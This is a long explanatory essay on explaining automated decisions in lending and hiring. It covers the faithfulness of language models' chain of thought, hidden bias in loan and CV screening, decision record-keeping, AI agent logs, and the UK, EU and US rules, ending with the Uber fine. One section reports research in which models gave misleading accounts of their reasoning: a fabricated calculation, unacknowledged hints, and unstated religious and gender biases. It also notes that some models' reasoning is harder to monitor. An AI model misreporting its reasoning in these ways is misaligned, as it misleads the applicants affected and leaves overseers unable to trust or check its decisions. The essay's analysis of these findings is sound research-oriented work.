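These are sensible, but an analyst could follow them all and still not know how much disagreement is too much. Mahale's filing rule provides a number. The company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report how many of the analyses agree. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct. A company could still raise its score by leaving out settings whose results disagree. Mahale requires a citation for each setting included, but an independent reviewer would also have to look for missing ones.

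### When a model explains itself

An employer or lender that uses a language model can get an explanation without mechanistic interpretability by asking the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The result reads much like what a careful employee would write.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it gave 95. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method, which children learn at school.

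They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped whatever internal process gave correct sums, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing forced those explanations to match the process.

The model's explanation is still a good justification, because adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens does prove that the answer is 95. For someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right, it is more useful than an account of the model's two pathways. It is useless only as evidence of how the model reached the answer, which is what we need when someone suspects that the model's real reason was different from the one it gave.

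In a more worrying example from the same research, the model had to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine as though it had calculated it, but the internal trace showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. Circuit tracing revealed that the explanation was misleading, although the researchers had designed the case and already suspected what they would find. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes an attempt to develop this into a general method by tracing circuits for individual sentences of a model's reasoning.

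### How often models leave out what influenced them

Most tests of faithfulness don't look inside the model. In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a suggested answer from the user. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they know the hint influenced it. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did.

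Some models acknowledge hints much more often than others, but the exact percentages depend on the classification method. When Young used three automated methods to classify the same 10,276 answers, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did, and a rejected candidate would probably see only the final answer.

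Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two. In the first, researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. In the second, they insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model relies on what it has written. A model can pass both tests and still leave out something that influenced its answer, because the answer can depend both on the written reasoning and on factors the reasoning doesn't mention.

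The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier problems it can be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model may need written steps for a difficult proof but probably doesn't need them to accept or reject a CV, so its stated reasons may be less faithful for the kind of decision that the law is most likely to require an explanation for.

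Newer models may not be any better. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Hidden factors in hiring and lending

Exam questions with hints are very different from decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to such decisions, asking seven language models to screen job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The job applications were CVs from an earlier study, and the loan and university applications were synthetic.

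Another language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might influence the decisions. For each factor, software produced two versions of many applications, for instance one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The researchers looked for factors that consistently shifted decisions in one direction. They then checked the written reasoning in the cases where the decision had changed, and counted a factor as hidden if at most 30% of those responses cited it.

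In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one and approved the other, with sensible-sounding reasons both times. The stated reason for the refusal was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to their income. The stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

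Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden preferences for women in five of the seven models when they made hiring decisions and in five when they made lending decisions. The hiring effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. Some models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone or in fluent English, but their stated reasons did not mention this. To test their method, the researchers instructed a model to follow a secret bias, and their software detected it 85% of the time.

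The results are somewhat uncertain because the software sometimes changed more than the intended factor, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the reported biases. The models tested are no longer the newest. "Bias" here means only a consistent shift in decisions, which may be legitimate, as when a job requires fluent English. A shift of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference for most applicants, so the stated reasons for those decisions may have been accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the reasons were accurate for any one applicant. The researchers ran each version only once, so a single changed decision could also have been due to chance.

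An explanation can mention a factor and still be dishonest. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did. In loan decisions, it would note someone's heritage and add that it was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts this as disclosure, but a model can call a factor irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

The loan example shows why a fluent rationale is weak evidence. A lender may refuse someone whose debts are too high, so the refusal on its own would look fine to a court, a regulator or the lender's own reviewer. The problem appears only when the refusal is compared with the approval. If a model can argue reasonably for either result, we learn little from its argument about what caused the decision. This is also a legal problem for US lenders, because a refusal letter must give the factors that the lender actually considered.

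A lender can test a model's stated reason by changing the factor it names. *Position* (2026) describes a check in which researchers alter the factors a model cited as decisive and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts, the lender can lower them and run the application again, several times to allow for chance. It should then restore the debts and change factors the stated reason left out, such as the applicant's name or religion. Caputo similarly wants agencies to test claims about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases, and to check every piece of evidence the system cites against the file.

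The lender could also make the stated reason true. Suppose it refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, and uses the language model only to copy the figures from the documents. Then the ratio both justifies and causes a refusal, and the applicant can check it with a calculator.

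## How an organisation puts an explanation together

Even when a refusal is based on a simple ratio, an applicant can check it later only if the lender kept the figures. Complaints often arrive months after a decision, when the data, the model and the staff may all have changed. The organisation then depends on its decision record, most of which it has to create when it makes the decision.

### One complaint, six months later

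For example, a bank refuses a credit card applicant in March because they score 170 and need 200. They fall short because the bank does not know the limit on their card from another lender, and so puts their credit use at 83%. In September, the applicant complains.

By then the other lender has started reporting the limit, and the bank has introduced a new scorecard and moved its cut-off. An employee enters the applicant's details into the current system, which approves them. The employee might reasonably conclude that the applicant's finances have improved and write to tell them so. In fact they owe exactly what they owed in March. To find the mistake, the bank needs six things from the time of the refusal:

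| Item | Who usually holds it | If it is missing | Can the bank recreate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data as they stood in March | Lending team, credit reference agency | Nobody can tell whether the data were wrong | Only if the agency kept a dated copy |
| Model version | Model developers or the provider | Nobody can recalculate the score | Rarely, unless someone archived it |
| Cut-off and other rules | Credit policy team | The score alone doesn't explain the refusal | Often, from minutes, change logs or other decisions |
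| Human action | Whoever handled the case | The bank can't show whether anyone considered it | No |
| Reasons generated | Team that runs the decision software | Nobody can compare the letter with the calculation | Yes, with the same data, model and settings |
| Letter sent | Customer service | The bank can't show what it told the applicant | Perhaps, from the applicant's copy |

The bank should keep both the agency's original report and the features it calculated from that report. Nobody could tell from "83%" alone that the bank's software had used the applicant's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. With only the report, someone would also need the old software to find out how the bank got 83%.

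A scorecard fits on one page, so an organisation can easily keep every version. A more complex model is harder to preserve because it may run only with particular versions of other software. Retraining it on the same data is a poor substitute for keeping the original, since equally accurate models can produce different decisions about people close to the cut-off.

The cut-off is easier to recover. If the highest score the bank refused that day was 199 and the lowest it approved was 201, the minimum score for approval must have been 200 or 201, provided no employee overrode the system.

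Nobody can recover a human action this way. An empty field might mean that no employee looked at the application, or that one did and wrote nothing down. The applicant's rights can depend on which it was, so the software should record "no human review" explicitly.

With the full record, the bank should first reproduce the original 170. If it gets another number, part of the record is wrong or missing, and the bank can't trust any further calculation. If it does get 170, it can correct the limit, score the application again and tell the applicant that they should have had the card.

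The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decisions, gives an organisation one month to act on a challenge, plus two more if the request is complex. It also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. Different departments usually hold the parts of an explanation, so the parts need a common reference number. In a 2019 consultation draft, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggested logging every explanation given to a person with a reference number, a time stamp and a link to the text. In an earlier post, the ICO also expected organisations to record whether the person had asked for human intervention, expressed a view or contested the decision.

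### Who supplies which part

The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, part of its guidance with the Turing Institute, divides the work among five roles. A product manager sets the requirements for the system, including what it must be able to explain. The development team builds and tests the model and extracts explanations from it. Implementers are the staff who use the model's output to make decisions. Compliance teams, including the data protection officer, check that all this is lawful and sometimes deal with complaints. Senior management has overall responsibility. In a small organisation, one person may fill several of these roles.

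Under the guidance, compliance teams and senior managers should get assurances from the product manager that the system provides adequate explanations. This is a weak check because the product manager is vouching for their own product. Asking the product manager to reconstruct an old case would be more convincing.

These people have to produce up to six types of explanation, which the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute define by content:

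| Type | What it covers | For the refused card |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language | The score, the cut-off and the points lost for credit use |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The credit team, any outside provider and a contact for reviews |
| Data | What data the organisation used in this decision, and how | The agency's March report and the substitute for the missing limit |
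| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid bias, and whether this person got equitable treatment | Tests for bias and evidence that everyone faced the same cut-off |
| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Results of the bank's tests, including error rates near the cut-off |
| Impact | How the organisation considers and monitors effects on the person and on society | What a refusal could mean for the applicant's access to credit |

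The bank can write most of the last three in advance, but it needs the March record to explain the rationale and the data. This applicant most needs the data explanation, but a bank short of time will be tempted to send the general material instead.

The six types are still a useful checklist, but their official status is uncertain while the guidance is under review following the 2025 Act. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as announced in the government notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft on automated decisions will inform a statutory code. The regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

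### When the bank bought the model

If the bank bought its scoring model from a specialist firm, the ICO's guidance on roles still gives the bank "primary responsibility" for making sure the system can produce an appropriate explanation. The bank must understand how the system works and how to get the necessary information out of it. The provider should give the bank's staff enough training and support to explain results accurately.

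This is reasonable, because the bank chose the product and the applicant has no contract with the provider. But it can leave the bank responsible for information that only the provider has. (In the EU, a provider whose score is decisive must explain it too, as in the SCHUFA case.)

The guidance suggests that a buyer of an off-the-shelf system without built-in explanations may need a second model alongside it. Such a model can only approximate the first one, and it is no help with a March decision if the provider replaced the first model in June. The bank therefore has to settle the matter in the purchase contract, which should give it:

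- documentation of the features, the treatment of missing data, the test results and the known weaknesses
- the score and main factors for every individual case, with the input data as the provider's system received them
- notice before the model changes, a version number on every score, and access to old versions for as long as people can complain
- help in disputes, including staff who can answer questions and permission to show confidential material to a regulator or court

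The deadlines matter as much as the list. If the provider has 30 days to answer a query, the bank will probably miss its own one-month deadline. The duties should also continue after the contract ends, because people may complain about old decisions after the bank has changed provider.

A large bank can negotiate these terms, but a small employer that subscribes to a recruitment tool may have to accept the provider's standard ones. The employer should at least export and save the score, factors and version for each candidate, if the tool allows this. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the regulator also plans guidance on buying AI tools, which small buyers could cite when dealing with providers.

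Some buyers do much less. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment describes employers who gave candidates only general information about a tool, or only referred them to another company's privacy policy, which can't explain why a particular candidate got a low score.

### The reviewer's own reasons

When a person takes part in a decision, the explanation should include their reasons. An employee who refuses an applicant with a passing score may be the only one who knows why. An employee who agrees with the score may have checked information the model didn't have, or may have confirmed it without checking anything.

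The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains that, for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record how the human was involved. The draft's chapter on safeguards extends this to reviews that follow a complaint.

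A note reading "Score 170, refusal confirmed" would not show any of this. For the March refusal, a useful note would be: "Agency report gives no limit for the second card. Customer's statement shows a limit of 5,000 and a balance of 1,000. Credit use corrected to 20%, new score 220, approved." A reviewer who upholds a refusal should be equally specific, for instance about which documents they compared and why the applicant's savings didn't change their mind. Either note should include the reviewer's name, the time and what was on their screen. A second person could then check the reasoning, which is a better test of a review than whether it changed the result.

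Many reviews would probably fail that test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that the decisions were solely automated. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The employer therefore has no human judgement to report to the rejected candidates, who are more likely than the successful ones to ask for reasons.

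The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Employers took part voluntarily, and the findings don't include how often managers departed from a score.

The available surveys don't fill this gap. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% said they did so significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. An organisation could truthfully say that it checks outputs without ever changing one. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely. This is weak evidence because Zinc sells to this market, but it fits the regulator's account of how managers treat low scores.

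Even a good figure would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who agrees with 99 recommendations out of 100 may be careless, or may be checking a model that is right 99% of the time. The bank could test this by adding files with known mistakes, such as a missing credit limit, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often they change a decision when they review it after a complaint, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A low rate would be less informative, since people with a good case may not have complained.

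### When an agent handles the case

Now suppose the bank gives the application to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work in several steps. It reads the form, searches the bank's lending policy, requests a report from the agency, calculates the applicant's credit use and asks an employee to approve a refusal. The bank may have no table of points to keep, and the result may depend on any of these steps.

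*Trustworthy Agentic AI* recommends structured records of tool calls, memory access, intermediate decisions and what the agent observed. For this application, the bank would need to log:

- the full prompt, including the bank's standing instructions and anything the agent took from its memory of earlier work
- the exact model version and settings
- the policy passages the search returned, as they read on that day
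- every request to a tool and the reply
- each approval, with the employee's name and what they saw before giving it

The last item shows how much weight the approval deserves. If the employee saw only the agent's summary ("applicant uses 83% of available credit, policy maximum 75%"), they approved the refusal without seeing that a limit was missing. The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but such reasoning often omits factors that influenced the model's output, so it can't replace the rest of the log.

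If the bank reran the case in September, the agent would request a new agency report, which now includes the missing limit, and might find a newer lending policy. To rerun the case fairly, the bank has to give the agent the stored replies from March. Even then the answer may differ, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the provider may have withdrawn the old version of the model.

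Suppose the bank reruns the case 20 times with the stored material and gets 14 refusals and 6 approvals. Chance may well have decided the original result, and the applicant would have good reason to ask for a human decision. The bank still wouldn't know why the March run ended in a refusal. Its only evidence is the log, which shows what the agent read and did but not how the model weighed it.

An agent's log may record hundreds of steps, too many for a complaint handler to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a standard log format as an open task. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an ICO suggestion that organisations may need a separate system to monitor logs, interpret them and intervene. If that system is another language model, someone will have to check its summaries against the original entries. Logs also hold a lot of personal data, including whole documents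 that had little to do with the decision, so the bank has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

The bank remains responsible when it uses an agent. According to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026), the ICO considers organisations responsible for an agent's use of personal data, although each company's legal role is harder to work out when several are involved. Richard Nevinson, an ICO director, said in October that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO (2026) had already promised dedicated guidance on agents. It also opened a call for evidence, with a deadline of 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

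### Measuring what an organisation can't explain

A bank may discover that it can't explain its decisions only when someone complains. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring the problem continuously. The central measure, the Explainability Debt Score, is the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation reaches a set quality. The quality of an explanation is a weighted sum:

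$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,S$$

*C* is the share of the variation in the model's prediction that SHAP attributes to the eight most important features. *A* measures how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the order of the features. *S* measures how similar the explanations for comparable decisions stay from week to week. A decision with *C* = 0.85, *A* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.9 scores 0.755, which just passes the general threshold of 0.75 but fails the threshold of 0.90 for transactions above $10,000.

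For a year, Pathak applied this to a weekly sample of 500 decisions from a system that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. The system's accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Pathak attributes two thirds of the rise to a change in how often customers made transactions, compared with the training data. For transactions above $10,000, the score was 0.62. When auditors asked why the system had denied a particular transaction, the company could not give an explanation that met the required standard.

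The case supports the idea that explanations can get worse while accuracy stays the same. But Pathak's main claim, that the method predicted a breach of the company's limit six months ahead, does not match the figures. The limit was 0.25 and the score on the day of the audit was 0.23, so there was no breach. The reported growth of 0.008 a week would have added about 0.41 over the year, but the actual rise was 0.12. The sample also deliberately over-represented large transactions, so a score of 0.23 doesn't mean that 23% of all decisions lacked a good explanation.

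A more basic problem is that *Q* measures whether explanations are compact, consistent and stable, but not whether they are true. An explanation also scores lower when SHAP and LIME disagree, even if neither is faulty. The score leaves out the cut-off, the reviewer's notes and the letter. The bank could have a debt score of zero even if it had lost the March agency report. Pathak acknowledges that language models would need a different version.

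No survey or audit seems to count how many organisations can reconstruct their past decisions. In *The right to an explanation nobody can give*, Murphy (2026) writes that staff in the UK public sector are repeatedly unable to trace how systems arrive at their outputs, partly because so many suppliers are involved. Murphy runs a company that sells traceable data platforms and gives no figures, so the claim is worth investigating but isn't an established finding.

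An organisation can count for itself how many past decisions it can still reconstruct. The bank could pick 50 refusals at random from six months ago and ask an employee who had no part in them to find the data, reproduce the score and check the result against the refusal letter. If all 50 attempts succeed, the bank can be 95% confident that it would fail for fewer than about 6% of refusals from that period. Last week's refusals would be a much easier test, because the data and the model would probably not have changed.

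## What regulators ask for and how they check it

A bank can test itself by picking 50 old refusals and trying to reconstruct them, and a regulator might ask it to do the same. Unlike a refused applicant, who wants to know about one decision, a regulator wants to know how the system treats everyone. It can also compel the bank to hand over its records, so it doesn't have to take the bank's word.

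### One missing credit limit, or hundreds

The applicant whose other card had no reported limit could show that the bank got one decision wrong. A regulator would ask how many other people the same gap had affected. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank refused 10,000 people last year, and 1,500 of them had a card with a missing limit. The regulator tells the bank to obtain the true limits for a random 200 of the 1,500 and run the scorecard again. Fifty of the 200 now pass. That suggests the bank wrongly refused about 375 of the 1,500 or, allowing for chance, between 285 and 465.

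The regulator could find this out without understanding the scorecard. It needed a database field that shows when a limit was missing, a copy of the scorecard that still runs, and the authority to make the bank do the work. The sample doesn't show which of the other 1,300 people should have had a card, so the next step would be to make the bank check them all.

### From a letter to a fine

Data protection authorities in the EU get their powers from Article 58 of the GDPR. An investigation can start with a letter ordering an organisation to provide any information the authority needs. The authority might ask which decisions the software makes, what triggers them and how many people they affected. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a bank that has lost its records can't just wait for the authority to prove a case against it.

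The authority can then check the written answers against documents and logs. It can carry out an audit, demand access to all the personal data and other information it needs, and enter the premises to look at the equipment. Logs are most useful when they contradict the written answers. For example, an employer might write that a manager considers every rejected candidate, while its logs show one manager rejecting 300 people in four minutes.

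The GDPR doesn't list testing a model as a separate power, but an authority could make it part of an audit, for instance by running pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation for a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks using the data and documents have failed to settle this. Under Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights can also ask for a technical test if it can't tell from the documents whether someone broke the law.

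An authority that finds a breach of the GDPR can order the organisation to answer a person's request, change how it uses data, or stop using it. For a lender, a ban on using its scorecard could easily cost more than a fine. Under the AI Act, authorities can make a provider correct a system or take it off the market.

Fines for breaching people's rights under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most duties on high-risk systems under the AI Act, the usual limit is €15 million or 3%. Authorities can impose a fine alongside an order or instead of one. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on how fines relate to the authorities' other powers, according to its *EDPB harmonises fining methodology and adopts final DSA-GDPR guidelines*.

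### What the AI Act requires in writing

Investigators can only inspect what someone has written down, and the AI Act specifies some of what must be recorded. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems: providers write technical documentation, they write instructions for deployers, and deployers explain decisions to the people affected. Most of these duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment tools, only from December 2027.

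| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV): the system's general logic, main design choices, what it optimises for, its data and signed test reports | Impact assessment (Article 27), for some deployers only |
| **Passed on to others** | Instructions for use (Article 13): purpose, accuracy, known limits, how to interpret the output and how to collect the logs | Notice to people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them (Article 26) |
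| **During use** | Monitoring of how the system performs after sale | Monitoring in line with the instructions; if a serious risk appears, suspending use and telling the provider and the authority (Article 26) |
| **Records** | Documentation for ten years | Logs under the deployer's control for at least six months (Article 26) |

If a complaint arrives six months after a refusal, as in the previous section's example, a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the relevant one. Banks have to keep their logs with the records that financial law requires. The Act also requires logs to help people notice risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require them to be enough to reconstruct a decision about one person.

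An impact assessment under Article 27 describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority. These duties apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens CVs with AI doesn't have to write an assessment, although recruitment is a listed high-risk use.

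How much the provider must explain depends on the wording of Article 13. The system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", with "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". Suppose one provider gives recruiters a score out of ten for each candidate and a table showing how well past scores predicted managers' ratings. Another provider also lists the factors behind each score. The first provider could argue that the table is enough for recruiters to interpret a 6, and the wording does not clearly rule that out.

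The employer may still need the individual factors to explain a rejection under Article 86. But Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore claim to have complied with Article 13 even though its customer can't comply with Article 86. The best counterargument is that the instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical ability the system has to explain its output, but this helps only if the provider built in such an ability.

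Sovrano and colleagues tried to make the duties more concrete. A legal expert among them grouped the AI Act's provisions into broader requirements. For each requirement, the team then marked whether it was mandatory, desirable or unspecified that explanations be faithful, stable or simple. They warn that the resulting scores aren't proof of compliance. RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability* (2026), a guide for banks, compares the Act's wording with that of several American regulators and complains that they all expect explainability but don't agree on what it means.

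### How bank supervisors handle models they can't follow

Bank supervisors were asking for something like explainability long before the AI Act, because a bank that misjudges its risks can fail. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on models. It was the standard American reference for fifteen years.

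In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compare the 2011 US guidance with similar documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. They wrote the paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, but the views are their own. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability, but it is implicit in all of them. A bank has to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. People who didn't build the model have to validate it, which includes judging whether its design makes sense. Under the US guidance, the staff who use a model should also be able to question its assumptions when the results look wrong.

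A deep neural network makes all of these tasks harder, because nobody can write out its logic in a form that a validator could challenge. According to the paper, supervisors apply stricter requirements to riskier models, and complexity is one source of risk, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strongest demands for explanation.

Explaining a model is even harder if the bank bought it. In a UK survey cited in the paper, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from someone else. For bought models, the 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on testing how changes to the inputs affected the outputs and on comparisons with other models. Japan's principles accept validation with the best information available. The UAE's central bank is much stricter and considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. International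 guidance for insurers suggests a middle course, using a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one.

### Proposals for models that don't meet the rules

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a strict reading of the existing rules would keep useful models out of banks. They would first require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs across various scenarios. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" but still falls short of the standard for explanations, a supervisor could grant a waiver.

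The waiver would come with conditions. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would regularly test whether the model gives consistent results, sometimes using outside testers, and would monitor its outputs. It might also need tighter control of its data, more human oversight and a mechanism that automatically stops the model in extreme situations. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

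The paper is more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion a bank must hold against losses. A bank profits from a low estimate of risk because it can then hold less capital. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of loan, or set a higher output floor, which is a minimum based on the standard formula. The international floor is 72.5% of the formula's result once fully phased in. If the standard formula requires €100 million and the bank's model produces €60 million, that floor raises the requirement to €72.5 million. A stricter floor of 85% would raise it to €85 million. The floor limits the damage from a wrong estimate even if the supervisor never learns how the model produced it.

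That is a sensible way to protect depositors, but it doesn't help an applicant who is refused. A supervisor's waiver of its own requirements doesn't release a bank from its duties to customers, and a US lender must still give specific reasons for a refusal, however well its model performs. The waiver also depends on someone measuring whether the gap is "limited", but the paper itself says that explainability is a matter of degree and that there is no accepted way to tell whether an explanation is correct or complete.

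### What replaced SR 11-7

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC instead withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The OCC announced the change to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Much of the old approach remains. Independent experts should still challenge a model, and they need enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation still includes reviewing the model's design, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it during use. If it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind a model, reviewers can use measures of interpretability or compare it with other models. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is finished should give more attention to the model's limitations, for example by restricting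 its use. The same principles apply to a model from a vendor that won't share its code.

Examiners will no longer criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank can decide that a model is unimportant enough to need only basic monitoring.

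The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a lender uses a language model only to copy figures from documents and then applies a fixed limit on debt payments, neither step is covered, even though a copying mistake could get an applicant refused.

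KPMG reports that the agencies said they would ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says this request was still only planned on 9 July. The US guidance currently says the least about the models that are hardest to explain.

### The Uber case

The largest fine so far for automated decisions followed a complaint about Uber and didn't involve a particularly opaque model. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to how little Uber had told them, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions that cut them off from the platform. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights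 group, had helped drivers seek the data behind such decisions.

Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the case. It began investigating in April 2021, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports, and worked closely with the CNIL. The complaint led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. The decision on deactivated accounts took until August 2026.

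The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, and Article 13, on informing people (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it permanently deactivated the account. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were locked out. The authority says Uber has since stopped these practices.

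Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports Uber's side in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The software flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete, but Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and other reasons for deactivation, and it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

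The size of the fine depended on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum was 4% of that, or €1.78 billion, and the fine comes to about 1.85%. The fine may be overturned. The trade publication PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

To reach its findings, the Dutch Data Protection Authority had to know what triggered a deactivation, whether anyone assessed the case before the deactivation took effect, what the driver lost, and what Uber had told drivers. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) treats the absence of any human assessment as the decisive point. The authority presumably also needed a general description of how the system worked, to see what Uber had left out when informing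 drivers.

The published findings don't depend on how the software detected a detour, how it weighted each rating or how often it flagged fraud correctly. Uber could have broken the same rule with a fraud detector that never made a mistake. A map of the model's internal circuits would not have helped, even if analysts could have agreed on one.

A driver trying to get an account back needed many details that the authority could ignore, such as which trip looked suspicious, what route the software predicted and whether it had data on a closed road. The fine doesn't provide any of these details. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation, and a court that hears the case might have to examine individual deactivations more closely.

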